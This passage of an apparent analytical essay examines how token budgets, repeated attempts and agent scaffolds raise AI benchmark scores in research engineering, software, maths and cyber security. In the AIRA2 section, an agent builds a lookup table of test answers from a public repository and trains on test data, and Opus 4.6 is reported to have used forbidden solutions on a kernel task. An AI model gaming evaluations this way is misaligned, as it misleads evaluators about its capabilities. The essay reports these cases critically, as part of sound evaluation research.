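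On the first two, the models answer questions without tools, and several attempts quickly beat one long one. On the other three, they work in a computing environment that preserves their files and earlier steps. There, a run with a tenth of the budget often ends before it makes useful progress, so splitting the budget helps only when the total is very large. Research engineering is much more like these three, since an agent has to understand the data, get its code working and train a model before it has a result worth improving.

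The ten-run figures are also generous, because they count a task as solved if any of the ten runs succeeds. An agent that had to choose one of the runs would gain less, and the advantage of two or three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro could easily disappear.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into shorter runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run than with ten short ones, and so did Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. The comparison included only six models and 12 FrontierMath problems, so the size of the trend is uncertain, but it fits the evidence that newer models make better use of long runs.

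The research-engineering results show a similar pattern. For GPT-4o on MLE-bench, several attempts look better than one long run. Both methods of modelling o1-preview's scores, when fitted to GPT-4o's scores, estimate a pass@4 of about 15 or 16%. The four attempts take 96 hours in total, and the single 100-hour run scored 11.8%. But choosing among the four at random would score only 8.7%, so to match the long run, the agent would need to choose well enough to gain nearly half the difference between 8.7% and pass@4. For the much newer Opus 4.8, one long run on EdgeBench beat six short ones, though the grader's feedback may have contributed.

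### Attempts that fail together

Repeated attempts help most when they fail for different reasons. If an agent uses the same unsuccessful approach every time, an eighth attempt is unlikely to succeed.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues studied this with 11,000 MLE-bench runs, which took 264,000 hours of GPU time and covered all 75 competitions and six language models, including o3 and Meta's Llama Maverick. They recorded the type of machine-learning model in each of the first ideas (up to five) that an agent proposed within a run. Separate runs with the same agent may differ more or less than these first ideas do, so the study is only indirect evidence about how much variety a fresh attempt would bring.

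The measure of diversity was Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of an agent's ideas that use model type i. H is 0 for an agent that always uses the same type and 2 for an agent that uses four types equally often. Agents with higher entropy tended to win more medals (r = 0.57).

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The entropy figure combines ideas from all the competitions, so an agent could score high by using one method for images and another for text, even if it never varied its approach to a single problem. A second measure avoids this by counting the different model types within each run. The three stronger language models used an average of 3.5 types in their first five ideas, compared with 2.8 for the three weaker ones. But stronger language models may know more methods and be better at writing code, in which case diversity would not be the cause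 of their medals.

To test the causal claim, Audran-Reiss and colleagues changed DeepSeek R1's instructions. The normal instructions encouraged the agent to vary its ideas and their complexity. The altered ones instead asked for ideas similar to the earlier ones. In the 22 easiest competitions, the medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% in a greedy scaffold and from 47.0% to 38.6% in a tree-search scaffold.

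About half of the fall came from two competitions, both on converting written text into its spoken form. With the altered instructions, the agent repeatedly tried to use T5, an existing language model, and ran out of time. With the normal instructions, it sometimes made the same mistake, but it also tried other methods that worked. Diversity helped here mainly by giving the agent alternatives to ideas it couldn't implement. The other 20 competitions account for a fall of only three or four points, and some of that may come from other effects of changing the instructions.

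It isn't clear whether this benefit will last. Agents that write better code should need less protection against failed implementations. Audran-Reiss and colleagues suggest that diverse ideas could become more important anyway, because choosing what to try will then be a larger part of the problem. But stronger models may supply less diversity. In experiments on open-ended idea generation, *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found that stronger models produced better individual ideas, but each additional idea added less variety. This might also help explain why newer models gain less from separate runs, though nobody has tested that explanation on research-engineering tasks.

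Other benchmarks give conflicting results on diversity. *FML-bench* (2025) tested agents on eight machine-learning research problems and found that those that explored more broadly improved more. A larger version, *FML-bench* (2026), compared six agents on 18 problems and found no significant link between the diversity of an agent's solutions and its final performance. A simple greedy agent did almost as well as the best tree-search agent.

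The newer study suggests that an agent does well by following the first promising direction when many changes would improve the result, but that broader search tends to work better when improvements are rare. The researchers built an agent that starts with a narrow search and broadens it when progress stalls, and it outperformed the other six. They had drawn the idea from the same benchmark, though, so the agent still needs to be tested on other tasks.

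## What agent software adds to the same model

An agent's scaffold controls more than how the agent searches for solutions. In the first comparisons on research engineering, changing the scaffold affected scores at least as much as switching to a better model did.

### One model in several scaffolds

On MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in OpenHands, another general-purpose scaffold, as well as in AIDE and MLAB.

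| Scaffold | Valid submission | Better than the median human team | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| OpenHands | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| MLAB | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

GPT-4o produced valid submissions at fairly similar rates with AIDE, OpenHands and MLAB, so the difference in medal rates came mostly from the quality of those submissions. About one valid submission in six won a medal with AIDE, compared with one in twelve with OpenHands and one in 55 with MLAB.

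Part of this difference arose because OpenHands and MLAB stopped early, while AIDE kept prompting the model for a better solution. MLAB also let the model open files thousands of lines long, which filled its context window. Chan and colleagues fixed the most obvious faults of this kind before the comparison, so even the 0.8% comes from a partly repaired scaffold.

AIDE's designers built it for Kaggle competitions, so they, rather than GPT-4o, arguably deserve some of the credit for the extra medals. This hardly matters for judging what a developer could do with the model, because the developer can write specialised software too. But it limits what the result implies about other work, since a scaffold that is good at searching for a higher leaderboard score may help little in research that has no leaderboard.

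PaperBench shows that changing the scaffold can also lower a score. Besides o1, Starace and colleagues tested two other models in the new scaffold, which prevented early stopping.

| Model | Original scaffold | New scaffold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% | +11.2 |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% | +5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% | −4.9 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had rarely stopped early, so it had little to gain from the ban on stopping. Starace and colleagues think the new prompts happened to suit OpenAI's models better. They suspect Claude would have beaten o1's 24.4% if they had kept the original prompts and only removed the option to stop.

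A single scaffold can therefore understate one model's ability and make another look better than it is. Claude led o1 by 7.8 points in the original scaffold and trailed it by 8.3 in the new one, and both gaps are far larger than the standard errors. To measure what each model can do, an evaluator should test it in several scaffolds and use its best score, which here is 24.4% for o1 and 21.0% for Claude.

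### How AIRA₂ works

These scaffolds were fairly simple. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more elaborate one, which a Meta-led team built to remove three bottlenecks in the agent that Toledo and colleagues had studied. That agent ran one experiment at a time, measured its own progress unreliably, and used fixed prompts that gave the model a single turn to respond.

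An agent that runs one experiment at a time is seriously limited when each experiment means training a model. On the slowest tasks, it may test only 1 to 20 candidate solutions a day. AIRA₂ has eight workers, each with its own high-end H200 GPU. A central program keeps a population of candidate solutions and their scores. Whenever a worker is free, the program gives it a candidate to improve or, 15% of the time, two candidates to combine, without waiting for the other workers to finish.

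The program prefers good candidates but doesn't always pick the best. If there are N candidates, it picks the one ranked r with a probability proportional to

(N − r + 1)^(1/T)

where T is a setting that controls how greedy the search is. At the chosen value of 0.2, the exponent is 5. With ten candidates, the best has a 45% chance, the next has 27%, and the bottom five share about 2%.

Each worker runs a ReAct agent, in which the model reasons, runs a command, reads the output and repeats until it decides to submit. The model can look at the data, try a small experiment or fix an error before submitting. The old agent had separate prompts for drafting, improving and debugging, and the model had to answer each one without seeing what its code did.

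In a competition on predicting magnetic interactions between atoms, the agent added a second prediction target and its score fell. It then saw in the logs that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours available and that the model was still improving. It trained a larger model for longer and earned a bronze medal, then reached gold after further refinements. None of the rival agents that Hambardzumyan and colleagues examined had won a medal in this competition.

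To measure progress reliably, AIRA₂ splits the labelled data once, before the search begins. The agents can train on 80% of it. Another 10% is used to score candidates during the search, and the last 10% is used to choose which candidate to submit. The central program calculates every score, and the agents never see the labels in either of these smaller sets.

For example, in a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, an agent's checking code confused text labels with numbers. The scoring function then returned an error of zero, a perfect score, for any predictions. A search that relied on this score would have kept a mediocre solution as its best candidate for the rest of the run.

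### Removing one part at a time

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA₂ on 30 of the MLE-bench competitions, with three 72-hour runs per competition. Most experiments used Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. The main measure was percentile rank, 100 × (N − R)/(N − 1), where R is where the agent would have placed among N entries, so scores range from 0 for last place to 100 for first.

They then removed or reduced one part of the system at a time.

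| Version, with Gemini 3.0 Pro | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, eight GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Four GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| No hidden evaluation | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| No sharing between workers | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Single-turn prompts instead of ReAct agents | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |

The standard errors are around 3.5 to 4 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

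The hidden evaluation made the biggest difference by the end. Without it, the agent stopped improving after 24 hours and finished almost 20 points lower. At 24 hours, AIRA₂'s submission scored only about four points lower on the true test than the best candidate it had found, and the gap was slightly smaller at 72 hours.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also conclude from this experiment that earlier agents declined during long searches mainly because of inconsistent evaluation, such as lucky data splits and bugs. The usual explanation is that agents overfit to the data that guides the search. If so, choosing the final submission on that same data should have produced steadily worse results. Instead, performance kept rising, and the results were almost as good as when the submission was chosen on untouched data. The researchers don't rule out real overfitting at larger budgets.

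Going from one GPU to four added 13 points at 72 hours, but going from four to eight added nothing measurable. Extra GPUs also helped only when the workers shared their results. Eight workers that always started from scratch, with the best solution chosen at the end, scored less than two points higher than a single worker that built on its earlier solutions. This resembles the EdgeBench result in which one continuous run beat several fresh ones.

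The ReAct agents helped less than I expected, and their advantage shrank from 5.5 points at three hours to 2.3 points at 72 hours. Given enough time, the search could compensate for single-turn prompts by passing error messages from one attempt to the next. An evaluator can therefore partly make up for a weak scaffold by running the agent longer, but more time did not help the agent with the unreliable evaluation.

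Other teams' results with Gemini 3.0 Pro show how much the whole scaffold can matter. After 24 hours on one GPU, the agent that AIRA₂ replaced scored 39.5, and FM-Agent 2.0, a rival scaffold, scored 69.6. The same model therefore gained about 30 points from better software, though the types of GPU may have differed. AIRA₂ scored 56.8 with one GPU and needed several to match FM-Agent 2.0, but it also held back a fifth of its training data, which the rivals didn't.

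### What two more days added

The headline results differ between the two versions of the paper. In one, the average percentile rank is 71.8 at 24 hours and 76.0 at 72 hours. In the abstract that Meta published in April 2026, Hambardzumyan and colleagues report 81.5 and 83.1. Both versions use the same scaffold, and the higher scores come from replacing Gemini 3.0 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference of almost ten points at 24 hours is therefore progress between models, not elicitation headroom.

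The headroom, meaning the gain within each model, is small. Tripling the time from 24 to 72 hours added 4.2 points for Gemini 3.0 and 1.6 for Gemini 3.1, or about 2.7 and 1.0 points per doubling. Between 3 and 24 hours, each doubling had added about 4.0 points for Gemini 3.0 and 3.3 for Gemini 3.1.

Some of this slowdown comes from measuring progress by percentile rank. Each step up the leaderboard means beating stronger competitors, and near the top there are few places left to gain. In a competition with 1,000 entries, an agent that climbs from 30th to 10th gains only two percentile points but enters the gold-medal range. Over the same two days, Gemini 3.1's percentile rank rose by 1.6 points, while its gold-medal rate rose from 41.1% to 52.2%, or ten more golds in 90 runs. How much the extra time helped depends on how much one values an excellent solution over a very good one.

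The results for individual competitions also support this. After 24 hours, Gemini 3.0 was above the 95th percentile in 13 of the 30 competitions, so it could gain at most five points in any of them. In another seven, it was still below the 40th percentile after 72 hours. One of these was the New York taxi competition, in which o3 had never won a medal in 20 runs. Gemini 3.0 gained more than ten points in each of six competitions between these two groups, and those gains account for about 70% of the total improvement.

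### A scaling law with a built-in ceiling

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula for the percentile rank P after t hours with N workers:

P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

For Gemini 3.0, the fitted values are α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854. With base-10 logarithms, the formula gives about 60, 74 and 78 for eight workers at 3, 24 and 72 hours, close to the actual 59.9, 71.8 and 76.0. It explains 98% of the variation across runs with one, two, four and eight workers.

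However, it doesn't estimate where the plateau is, because it assumes that the score approaches 100 as time or workers increase without limit. With the fitted values, eight workers would take about 26 years to reach a score of 90. The S-curve for EdgeBench at least estimates its ceiling from the data.

The formula is more useful for predicting the results of large runs from small ones. Hambardzumyan and colleagues assumed that β depends on the scaffold and not the model. They kept its value, refitted α and γ to Gemini 3.1's runs with one and two workers, and predicted the result of the run with eight, with a typical error of 3.6 points.

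That's a good result for a calibration that needs few resources, but the agent improved sooner and then flattened out more than the formula predicted. The formula gives about 62, 82 and 87 at three, 24 and 72 hours, whereas the real scores were 71.7, 81.5 and 83.1. An evaluator who used the formula to estimate the gain from the last two days would have expected 4.5 points instead of 1.6 and overstated the headroom.

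The same formula gives the best way to divide a fixed number of GPU-hours, C = N × t. The product of the two logarithms is largest when γt = βN, which gives

N = √(γC/β)

For 192 GPU-hours, which eight workers use in a day, this means ten workers for 19 hours with Gemini 3.0 but only four workers for 48 hours with Gemini 3.1. McFadyen and colleagues likewise found that newer models gained less from dividing a budget between separate runs. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers for Gemini 3.1, because the formula fits that model's early scores poorly.

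### When a better scaffold finds the answers

AIRA₂ was also tested on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine-learning research. On 11 of them, it beat the best published result recorded in the benchmark. Hambardzumyan and colleagues read the code behind these 11 results and found problems with five.

The worst case was FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. The agent downloaded the dataset's public repository, extracted the answers to the test questions and built a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a published best of 0.78. On another task, it trained on data that included the test set. Four of the six results without such problems were on predicting the properties of molecules, where the agent trained its models from scratch. It mostly won these by combining known methods well, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues don't claim it found any fundamentally new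 ones.

A scaffold that gives a model more time, tools and internet access also gives it more opportunities to find leaked answers. Some of the apparent headroom may therefore be cheating, and an evaluator can only tell by reading the record of what the agent did. The April abstract counts only the six clean results.

### Anthropic's kernel task

Developers can also find large scaffold effects in their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a task in which the model must speed up a kernel, a small piece of code that does heavy calculation on a chip. Opus 4.6 achieved at best a 190-fold speed-up in Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold one in an experimental scaffold.

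Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about eight hours to reach a 200-fold speed-up and 40 hours to reach 300-fold. The same model therefore fell just short of a day's expert work in one scaffold and far exceeded a working week's in the other. Converting speed-ups to hours exaggerates the difference, because an expert needs five times as long to reach 300-fold as 200-fold, for code that is only 1.5 times as fast. Still, a 2.2-fold difference in the speed of the final code is large.

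Both figures are the best of repeated attempts, and such figures are noisy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic considers generally weaker than Opus 4.6, reports a best speed-up of 222.5-fold in the standard scaffold, 17% higher than the best for Opus 4.6. With the experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6's best was 125% higher than with the standard one, which seems too large a difference to be due to luck. But Anthropic's chart of repeated runs leaves out the experimental scaffold, so readers can't tell whether 427-fold was typical or exceptional.

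Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 consistently used forbidden solutions in two subtasks of a kernel evaluation. The company doesn't say whether this affected the 427-fold result, but it believes such problems didn't change its overall assessment of the model.

Anthropic concluded that the result "suggests some capability overhang constrained by current tooling rather than fundamental model limitations". "Overhang" here means roughly the same as headroom. I think the conclusion is right for kernels, where an agent can measure its progress quickly and exactly, so a scaffold can try many variations and keep the best ones. Most research gives much slower and vaguer feedback.

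Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether three months of better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model was already good enough. Anthropic then contacted the other five and found that they had either had an easier standard in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. Its final count was zero out of 16. Anthropic describes no similar check on the eleven who thought it unlikely, so the follow-up could only lower the count. Several respondents also felt that Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for the job but that context, tools and scaffolding were holding it back in ways that would take significant effort to fix.

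### Whether strong models still need specialised scaffolds

Much of the 2026 evidence suggests that specialised scaffolds (many papers now call them harnesses) add less to strong models than to weak ones. The most relevant study, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), compares two scaffolds for machine-learning engineering. One is MLEvolve, which uses tree search, and the other is a plain scaffold in which the model works through a single session. Weaker models did better with MLEvolve, but as models got stronger, the plain scaffold came to match or beat it.

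The proposed explanation is that developers now train their models inside coding-agent loops, where the models learn to plan, run code and debug over many turns, so they no longer need a scaffold to organise this work. If so, the developer has already done this part of the elicitation during training, which leaves less for the evaluator to gain by adding a scaffold.

The trend is similar in software engineering. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing real bugs in open-source programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored from 73.2% to 77.6%.

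The fall in the spread between scaffolds from 20 points to 4 overstates how much their effect shrank. The newer figures cover only three scaffolds and mix two models, and scores have less room to differ near the top of a test. The best scaffold had 30% fewer failures than the worst with the older model and 16% fewer with the newer ones, so the effect declined but did not disappear.

Very simple scaffolds can also do well. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that the deliberately minimal mini-SWE-agent reaches about 74% on the same test. It presents the idea that better models need less scaffolding as a hypothesis and predicts that long interactive sessions will need memory management that short benchmark runs don't.

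Other results seem to contradict this. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites HAL, a public comparison of agents, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold for software engineering, and 34% in a generalist scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, respectively. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) used three scaffolds and five recent models to test whether stronger models show smaller gaps on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. According to *Mingbird* (2026), the scaffold changed a single model's score by as much as 28 points. That maximum doesn't show whether the gaps were smaller for the strongest models, since the five also included Anthropic's smaller ones.

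I don't think these results contradict each other much. The HAL result shows that an unsuitable scaffold can still ruin a strong model's score, while the results on plain scaffolds show that more elaborate instructions add little once a model has suitable tools and a sensible loop. Evaluators mainly have to worry about choosing an unsuitable scaffold.

An average score can also hide differences in which tasks each scaffold solves. *ReCreate* (2026) ran one model in five scaffolds on a set of software bugs. The best scaffold solved 147 bugs and the five together solved 184, but only 52 were solved by every scaffold. *ReCreate* treats the 37 bugs that the best scaffold missed and another solved as headroom that a better scaffold could recover. Some of that gain may come from the extra attempts, since five runs in one scaffold would also solve more bugs in total than a single run.

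*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives clearer evidence that scaffolds change how a model approaches a task. It studies CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce a paper's results from its published code. Claude Opus 4.5 read results from images in 3% of cases in one scaffold and 62% in another, and GPT-5.4 showed almost the same contrast. Agents did better when they fixed the existing code (96% success) than when they rewrote it (68%). However, this comparison covers only 26 tasks, and agents may have resorted to rewriting on the harder attempts. A scaffold that leads a model to use a worse method could therefore lower its score without causing a visible fault such as a crash or an early stop.

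For research engineering, I expect a decent plain scaffold to show much more of a strong model's ability than MLAB showed of GPT-4o's. But it can't supply extra hardware or a trustworthy score. AIRA₂ gained most from these two things, and only a few points from letting the model debug interactively. A large laboratory could provide both to a model that an outside evaluator had tested for a day on one GPU. Anthropic's kernel result is another reason for caution, since a strong model's best speed-up more than doubled there at a time when plain scaffolds were already doing well on other tests.

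## Whether other domains gain less from extra effort

Longer runs, more attempts and better scaffolds can raise research-engineering scores. The argument's second premise is that these scores rise more than scores in other hazardous domains. The largest body of evidence on those domains comes from AISI, which gave recent models much bigger budgets on tests of software engineering, mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and cyber security.

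### Seven benchmarks and one protocol

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. They added AISI's existing results on two cyber-security benchmarks, which brought the number of models to twelve. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have results on all seven benchmarks.

Each run could use between 5 and 30 million tokens on the five main benchmarks, and 50 or 100 million on the cyber tests. All models used the same simple scaffold on the main benchmarks. When a run's context passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with a summary written by the model. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended if another language model judged three answers in a row to be equivalent. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it was told only that its answer had been saved.

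The table shows the average gains on the five main benchmarks. The usual budget is the most that published evaluations typically allow. The gain per doubling is the average between the usual budget and the limit. The last column shows how much the models gained between their first answer and the best result they reached by resubmitting.

| Benchmark | Usual budget and limit tested, in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per doubling | Gain from resubmitting |
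|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 | 10.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 | 17.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | under 0.1 | 14.2 |

Terminal-Bench gained only 1.3 points in total, but almost as much per doubling as FrontierMath. Its total is small because evaluators already give agents several million tokens on it. The headroom above a published score therefore depends partly on how many tokens evaluators in that field usually allow. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

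HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro gained almost nothing from extra tokens but about 14 points from resubmitting. Published evaluations usually accept only one answer, so they can miss much of what models could do on HealthBench, even though its scores levelled off within the usual token budget. Models got 90% of the gain from resubmitting within three submissions and then mostly repeated themselves. Without feedback, every HealthBench run ended because of repeated answers, whereas about a third of Terminal-Bench runs used their whole token budget, which helps explain why Terminal-Bench's curve was still rising.

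Some of HealthBench's 14 points may be grading noise. McFadyen and colleagues compared the language model that graded the answers with two stronger ones. The grader's errors had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale of 0 to 1 and were about as often too high as too low. Such errors cancel out in an average over many answers, as the researchers argue, but each run's score here comes from its highest-graded answer, which is more likely to be one the grader overrated. If a model gave three equally good answers and the errors were independent, the highest grade would on average be about 0.2 too high.

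### Percentages or percentage points

AISI gives different figures in its summary of this work. Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on software engineering and about 22% on "maths and academic tasks", though the budget for Humanity's Last Exam only went up to 5 million. AISI doesn't say whether these are percentage points or relative changes.

The 22% must be a relative increase. On FrontierMath, the average score rose from about 50.8% to 62.5% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, a gain of 11.7 points, or 23% in relative terms. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, so they can't have risen 22 points over the last part of that range.

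The 25% gain for software engineering is probably relative too. If so, it is about 13 points, because the models finished at around 66% on the two benchmarks. This is about 4 points per doubling of the budget, slightly more than on FrontierMath. Software engineering therefore benefited from extra budget about as much as mathematics did, but most of its gains came at budgets that evaluators already allow.

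### Cyber security

Of the domains AISI tested, only cyber security is usually treated as hazardous, so it matters most for the second premise. It also provides the strongest evidence against that premise, because all ten models that took AISI's short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the AI security company Irregular, found that raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8% of the tasks, or about 3.4% of the tasks per doubling. With the 50-million-token limit, a run cost only around $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it couldn't fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's.

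The effect on time horizons was larger. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon, at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to about 14. Another recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The larger budget also made progress over the past year look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper.

The 14-hour figure is very uncertain, and the suite is too easy to measure the best models' full headroom. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so 14 hours is an extrapolation. Only six tasks take at least eight hours, and few experts have been timed on them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI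 removed the limit. In the same report, AISI said success rates without the limit were too high to calculate a time horizon. Its later estimate relies on a statistical fit that penalises extreme values.

The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, is harder. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million tokens, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions by either model, although they would have seen partial progress if they had counted completed steps.

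The gains in research engineering aren't clearly larger than these. On EdgeBench, which mixes machine learning with other kinds of work, models gained 2 to 4 points per doubling of run time towards the end of a 12-hour run. On AISI's short tasks, each doubling of tokens made another 3.4% of the tasks solvable. In human time, Opus 4.6 gained at least fivefold from the experimental scaffold on Anthropic's kernel task, while the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks increased about sevenfold. These comparisons are rough because they compare hours with tokens and a scaffold with a budget, but they give no reason to think that cyber security has less headroom.

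The shapes of the curves are also evidence against the premise that other domains gain less from extra effort. EdgeBench gains shrank with each doubling of the budget for most models, while cyber gains stayed about constant. If that pattern continues at larger budgets, cyber security is further from its plateau and has more headroom in that sense, even if research engineering gains more from the next doubling.

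### Why long tasks need large budgets

One argument for the second premise is that AI research projects are long. AISI compared the time that 289 tasks take people with the fewest tokens any tested agent used to solve them. Of these tasks, 78 came from AISI's cyber suite and 211 were software tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Longer tasks needed more tokens, and the relationship roughly followed a power law:

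tokens = c × (human time)ᵃ

Here c is a constant, and a controls how quickly the token requirement grows. If a is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. AISI reports an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0 but doesn't say whether it applies to human time, as in this formula, or to tokens. It also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task.

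The table compares these figures with both possible meanings of the exponent, counting a week as 40 hours of work.

| Relationship | Tokens for an hour, relative to a minute | Tokens for a week, relative to a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens grow as time to the power 0.7–1.0 | 18–60 times | 230–2,400 times |
| Time grows as tokens to the power 0.7–1.0 | 60–350 times | 2,400–67,000 times |
| AISI's round figures | about 1,000 times | about 1,000,000 times |

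The round figures imply an exponent of about 1.8 on human time, which is higher than in either version of the formula. Reversing the formula brings it closer to these figures. But AISI plots tokens against human time and writes that tokens rise in proportion to that time. Both suggest that the exponent applies to time. The round figures may describe typical runs rather than the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, or they may be very approximate.

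The cyber time horizons are closer to the steeper relationship. The horizon was seven times as long with a budget 20 times as large, which implies that the budget needed grows as roughly the 1.5 power of the horizon. This isn't a clean test, because a model can fail a long task for reasons other than its budget. By contrast, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that, on a set of mathematical programming puzzles, the tokens needed per correct answer grew less than proportionally with human solving time, and that reliability limited the models on harder problems.

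How much a fixed token budget understates capability depends heavily on the exponent. Suppose 10 million tokens are just enough for a four-hour task. A 40-hour task would need 50 to 100 million tokens with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, but about 600 million with an exponent of 1.8.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that paying for more work on a bigger task is different from paying for better performance on the same task. If an agent's cost rises in line with the human cost, a week-long task is expensive for the agent for the same reason it is expensive for people. On this view, much of the apparent headroom on long tasks comes from budgets that are too small, and evaluators could fix that by matching the budget to the task's length.

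This supports a weaker form of the premise. A fixed token limit would constrain research projects that take people weeks or months more than it would constrain short cyber tasks. But this would be because the projects are longer, and a cyber operation that took months would have the same problem. AISI has tested the relationship only on cyber and software tasks, and it warns that other domains may differ.

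### The choice of tasks shapes the curve

The mix of task lengths in a benchmark may explain some of the apparent differences between domains. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues examined success on individual tasks to explain why average scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the budget. They found that successful runs on any one task use fairly similar numbers of tokens. Each task's success rate therefore follows an S-curve that rises over a narrow range of budgets, and the benchmark's curve is the average of these.

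Two benchmarks in the same domain could respond differently to extra tokens. For example, two hypothetical benchmarks might each have 50 tasks, all of which the model can solve with enough tokens. On the first, the model can solve five more tasks with each doubling from 1 million to about 1 billion tokens, so the score rises steadily by 10 points per doubling. On the second, every task needs between 1 million and 4 million tokens, so the score rises from 0 to 100% in two doublings and then stays flat.

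Software engineering seems to be one domain that gains less from extra effort. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose only 0.3 points when the budget nearly doubled, but MirrorCode, a newer benchmark, needs budgets many times larger. Adamczewski, Owen and Rein developed it at the research institute Epoch AI with METR. Agents have to rebuild 25 existing programs, including interpreters and cryptography tools, without seeing the source code. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest would take an engineer weeks to months without AI assistance.

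The original MirrorCode experiments allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt, except on the largest programs. Epoch AI now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days for its leaderboard. According to the news site The Decoder, many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, while one MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%, but every model failed on the most complex programs.

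These budgets don't show how much the models gained per doubling, but AISI reports that one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't. Memorisation may explain some of the success, since the programs are open source and the models have probably seen the code in training. Epoch AI thinks memorisation isn't the main reason, because models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild some for which they did show signs.

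Someone who tested software engineering only with SWE-Bench Pro would have concluded that the domain had almost no headroom left. One benchmark per domain is therefore not enough to establish which domain has the most headroom. This also applies to AI research, where neither MLE-bench nor PaperBench is enough on its own.

### No shared test with AI research

None of AISI's seven benchmarks measures AI research, and no published study seems to have tested AI research and other hazardous domains across the same range of budgets, though a few come close.

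METR's task suite includes both kinds of work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes it as 157 tasks in software, machine learning, cyber security and reasoning, plus five RE-Bench environments and 66 very short software actions. METR uses all these tasks to estimate one time horizon per model. Separate curves for machine learning and cyber security would test the premise much more directly, though five RE-Bench environments are too few for a precise result.

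*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) compares mathematics, programming and agent tasks under several fixed protocols. But it doesn't include a hazardous domain or plot a full curve of scores against budgets, and its token allowance was three times as large for agent tasks as for the others. EdgeBench gave all its tasks the same 12 hours, but its curves don't separate machine learning from its other tasks.

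The claim that headroom is largest in AI research is therefore unproven, and the cyber results make it doubtful. AISI guesses that extra budget helps most where agents can check their work, so headroom may depend more on how easily a task can be checked than on its domain. AI research includes both easy and hard cases, since an agent can measure a program's speed in seconds but may need days to learn whether an idea improves a large model.

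### Biology

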